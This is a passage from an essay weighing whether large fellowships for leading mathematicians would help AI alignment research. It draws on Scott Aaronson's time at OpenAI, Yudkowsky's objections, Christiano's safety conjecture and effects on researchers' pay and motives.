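He also cared about how the work would look to others. When some people online criticised him for joining only once the subject had become respectable, he admitted it. He had waited until he could point to systems like GPT-3 to justify himself to critics. He thought this was reasonable because few research programmes succeed for decades against the scientific mainstream, but he acknowledged that his reasoning might be self-serving. His reluctance is an example of image motivation that didn't involve money. Colbourn's emphasis on prestige makes sense for someone like him, though a new fellowship has little prestige until some respected people have joined it.

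Aaronson's later choices are the closest these cases come to a free-choice measure. He left OpenAI in 2024, and as a temporary contractor he had no shares in the company to give him a reason to stay loyal. In *Openness on OpenAI*, written shortly before he left, he called it a huge mistake to have mostly avoided the subject for 15 years and said he would keep looking for problems in it. He could have gone back to working only on quantum computing, which he had called his main intellectual love, but when he announced his grant in 2025, he already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on alignment.

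Payment evidently didn't destroy the scientist's interest, which began before the contract. But he may have expected grants if he stayed in the field, so his choice wasn't quite as free as that of a student left alone with a puzzle and some magazines. The case suggests that a funder can hire an eminent scientist who is already curious without ending that curiosity, but it is weak evidence about someone who joins for the money and hopes to become curious later.

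### Whether they would recognise good work

Yudkowsky has another objection, which would apply even if every Fields medallist accepted the offer. In a passage that Colbourn quotes, he argues that nobody can expect great alignment work from paying $5 million each to "legible geniuses from other fields". These people earned their reputations in subjects where it soon becomes clear whether a result is right, and they may do less well in a subject where it doesn't. They and their funders probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie or be able to tell good work from bad.

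This argument is about ability and judgement. It would apply equally to a medallist who worked on alignment unpaid, out of love for the subject, so evidence about crowding out cannot rebut it.

Aaronson's experience partly supports it. In April 2023 he told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) that he had got stuck on the big questions. The theorems he hoped to use apply to things with a mathematical definition, such as whether White can force a win at chess. Ilya Sutskever, one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment effort, kept asking him in their weekly calls for a definition like that of an AI that loves humanity, but nobody has one. Most of the progress in understanding neural networks came from experiments, and he thought OpenAI's engineers could do any experimental work he could do, and do it better.

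So he looked for a smaller problem that suited his skills and found one in watermarking. His method hides a statistical signal in a language model's choice of words, without making the text worse, so that someone with the right key can later tell that the model wrote it. OpenAI never used the method, partly for fear of losing customers, but Google DeepMind deployed something very similar. Some alignment researchers told him that catching students who cheat was not the problem they were worried about. In October 2025, after more than three years, he still had no systematic answer to what theory could contribute, only a collection of problems where it had helped or might help.

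Aaronson recognized that he was stuck and said so in public, which Yudkowsky's argument would not lead one to expect. His case counts against the view that every paid genius will mistake clever but irrelevant work for progress, although a critic could say that he drifted towards the kind of problem he already knew how to solve.

Colbourn answers that existing experts would choose the fellows and discuss ideas with them. They could also supply the problems. Aaronson describes one from Christiano that a pure mathematician might enjoy. A neural network receives 20 binary digits and produces ten numbers. If each number is as likely to be negative as positive, all ten will be negative for about one input in 1,024. An ordinary random network should therefore do this for roughly a thousand of the million or so possible inputs. If an all-negative output stands for disaster, and a particular network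 never produces one, that would be an astonishing coincidence unless something about the network explained it. Christiano conjectures that networks like this always have a short, checkable piece of evidence that would show with high confidence that they are safe.

Aaronson doubts the conjecture, but he likes that it has an answer. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out which kinds of network the question makes sense for. Here the mathematicians don't need to know where the real difficulties in alignment lie, because Christiano has already made that judgement for them. He could be wrong. Aaronson told AXRP that the link between this line of research and a safe AI had always been stronger in Christiano's mind than in his own.

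The experts disagree as well. A commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, an online proposal from 2022, pointed out that Christiano and Yudkowsky had never agreed on whether one of Christiano's main ideas was promising, although both knew the subject extremely well. If they can't agree, a panel would struggle to decide which of ten fellows deserved a bonus. This is a practical reason to pay people regardless of what they produce, apart from any harm that bonuses might do. Colbourn does suggest a further $5 million for solving a well-specified part of the problem, which could work for a question like Christiano's but would work badly for deciding which questions to ask.

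Colbourn's general reply to Yudkowsky is that somebody should try it and find out. That is reasonable, but the trial would be a real test only if the funder and both sides agreed beforehand on what would count as success. Otherwise, if ten medallists spent a year on alignment and published nothing, Colbourn could say that good ideas take longer, and if they published a lot, Yudkowsky could say that the work missed the point.

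### Whether the sum would harm the field's reputation

Colbourn himself worried that if the offer came from a lone cryptocurrency millionaire, scientists might take him for a crackpot and think less of the whole field of AI alignment, so he showed his draft only to selected people at first. He also wondered whether such large sums were too outrageous for universities, and whether the offer should be modelled on sport, where people are used to them.

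In 2022 the idea of paying leading scientists to work on alignment was part of a wider argument about lavish spending in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied much of the money for alignment research. Colbourn wrote that the movement had a great deal of money and was looking for very large projects. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposed paying a thousand respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, plus $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers couldn't fault. It predicted that the researchers would fail and counted this as an advantage, because they would then admit that the problem was hard.

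Some readers thought the movement should be more careful. One didn't want to use up the resources of "good-natured people like Sam Bankman-Fried" and suggested starting with no more than five researchers at half that price. He wrote that even the roughly six million dollars this might cost would be a lot to waste. Others objected that companies would be furious to lose their staff for three months, or that the researchers would come back claiming to have solved the problem. Within months, FTX collapsed, which made the description of Bankman-Fried look naive and changed the argument from how much to spend to whose money it was.

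Defenders of big spending reasonably argued that if alignment matters as much as they believe, five million dollars is a small price for even a slight chance of an important idea, and that a large offer might make other scientists take the subject seriously. But whether it does depends on how they interpret the payment. If a famous researcher comes to think alignment is a serious problem, people will give her opinion less weight once they learn she was paid a million dollars to think about it.

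The same difficulty applies to hiring famous people for their influence. In *Scott Aaronson is joining OpenAI to work on AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion from 2022, one commenter suspected that the greatest benefit of paying Aaronson would be the signal to researchers, funders and policymakers that the problem was legitimate. If so, a very high salary could have spoiled that signal, since his move was persuasive partly because people could see that he joined because the questions interested him.

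### Three meanings of "mercenary"

People who worry that a large offer would make alignment seem mercenary may be thinking of its effect on the scientist, on her colleagues in mathematics, or on the people who already work on alignment for much less. The scientist may feel that she is doing it for the money, even if nobody else thinks so. Her colleagues may wrongly believe that she is. An alignment researcher may trust her motives and still resent earning a thirtieth of her pay.

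The table shows how each feature of an offer would probably affect these people. Most entries are predictions from theories and experiments on payment, since nobody has tested them with offers of this size.

| Feature of the offer | The scientist herself | Her colleagues | Lower-paid alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on results | More pressure, and a stronger sense of working for the money | Little difference, as they mostly notice the total | May seem fairer, because she has to earn it |
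| Publicity about the amount | Pressure to deserve it | They can compare it with an ordinary salary | They can compare it with their own |
| Who pays | Matters if the payer wants a particular answer | A university looks better than a controversial donor | Worse if the same funder turned them down |
| Freedom to choose the problem | Protects her sense that the work is hers | Makes her look less like a hired hand | May annoy them if she knows less than they do |
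| A short trial first | Lets her find out whether she likes the work | Suggests that her interest came before the money | Gives her time to learn from them |
| Research money instead of income | Gives her less reason to think she is in it for the pay | Hard to mistake for greed | Can create jobs for them |

The conditions of the offer probably matter more to the scientist than its publicity. Aaronson wrote in 2024 that he never wanted to speak for an organisation instead of himself, or to let one restrict what he said in public about the main problems he worked on. A fellowship with such restrictions might make the mathematician feel bought, whatever the salary. Colbourn fears that generous pay could give fellows a taste for riches and lead them to jobs making AI more powerful. That could happen even if the pay didn't change them, because a year on alignment would make them better qualified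 for offers like Meta's, and the price effect could be enough to draw them away.

The mathematician's colleagues will judge her motives by what they can see. Aaronson answered two criticisms of his move to OpenAI, that he had waited until the subject was fashionable and that OpenAI might only want to use his name, but neither was about greed. He had kept his university post and his quantum research, and had said publicly what would interest him before OpenAI approached him. His critics therefore had little reason to suspect that he had come for the money. The mathematician could give her colleagues similar evidence by spending a few months on the problem at her normal salary, though this would help less if they knew she stood to receive five million dollars afterward.

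Researchers already in the field would have the most reason to compare their pay with the fellows'. One $5 million fellowship would pay 33 alignment researchers $150,000 each for a year. Colbourn thinks that a separate fellowship would largely avoid the trouble that unequal pay causes inside an organisation. It would at least keep the fellows off the same payroll, but researchers could still compare their pay. In the comments on his proposal, a reader with a master's degree from Oxford offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000, arguing that people like him were a more realistic bet than Tao. Colbourn sensibly asked to see his work, but a funder who advertised $5 million fellowships would have to respond to many such offers.

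This resentment could also damage the research. Colbourn's plan relies on leading alignment researchers to choose the fellows, explain the problem to them and tell them when an idea won't work. He admits their time is valuable but thinks this would be a good use of it, since a fellow might have a better chance of solving the problem than they do. Some would agree, but others might be less willing to spend an afternoon a week teaching someone who earns thirty times as much. Without their help, the fellows would be in the position Yudkowsky described, unable to tell whether their work was any good.
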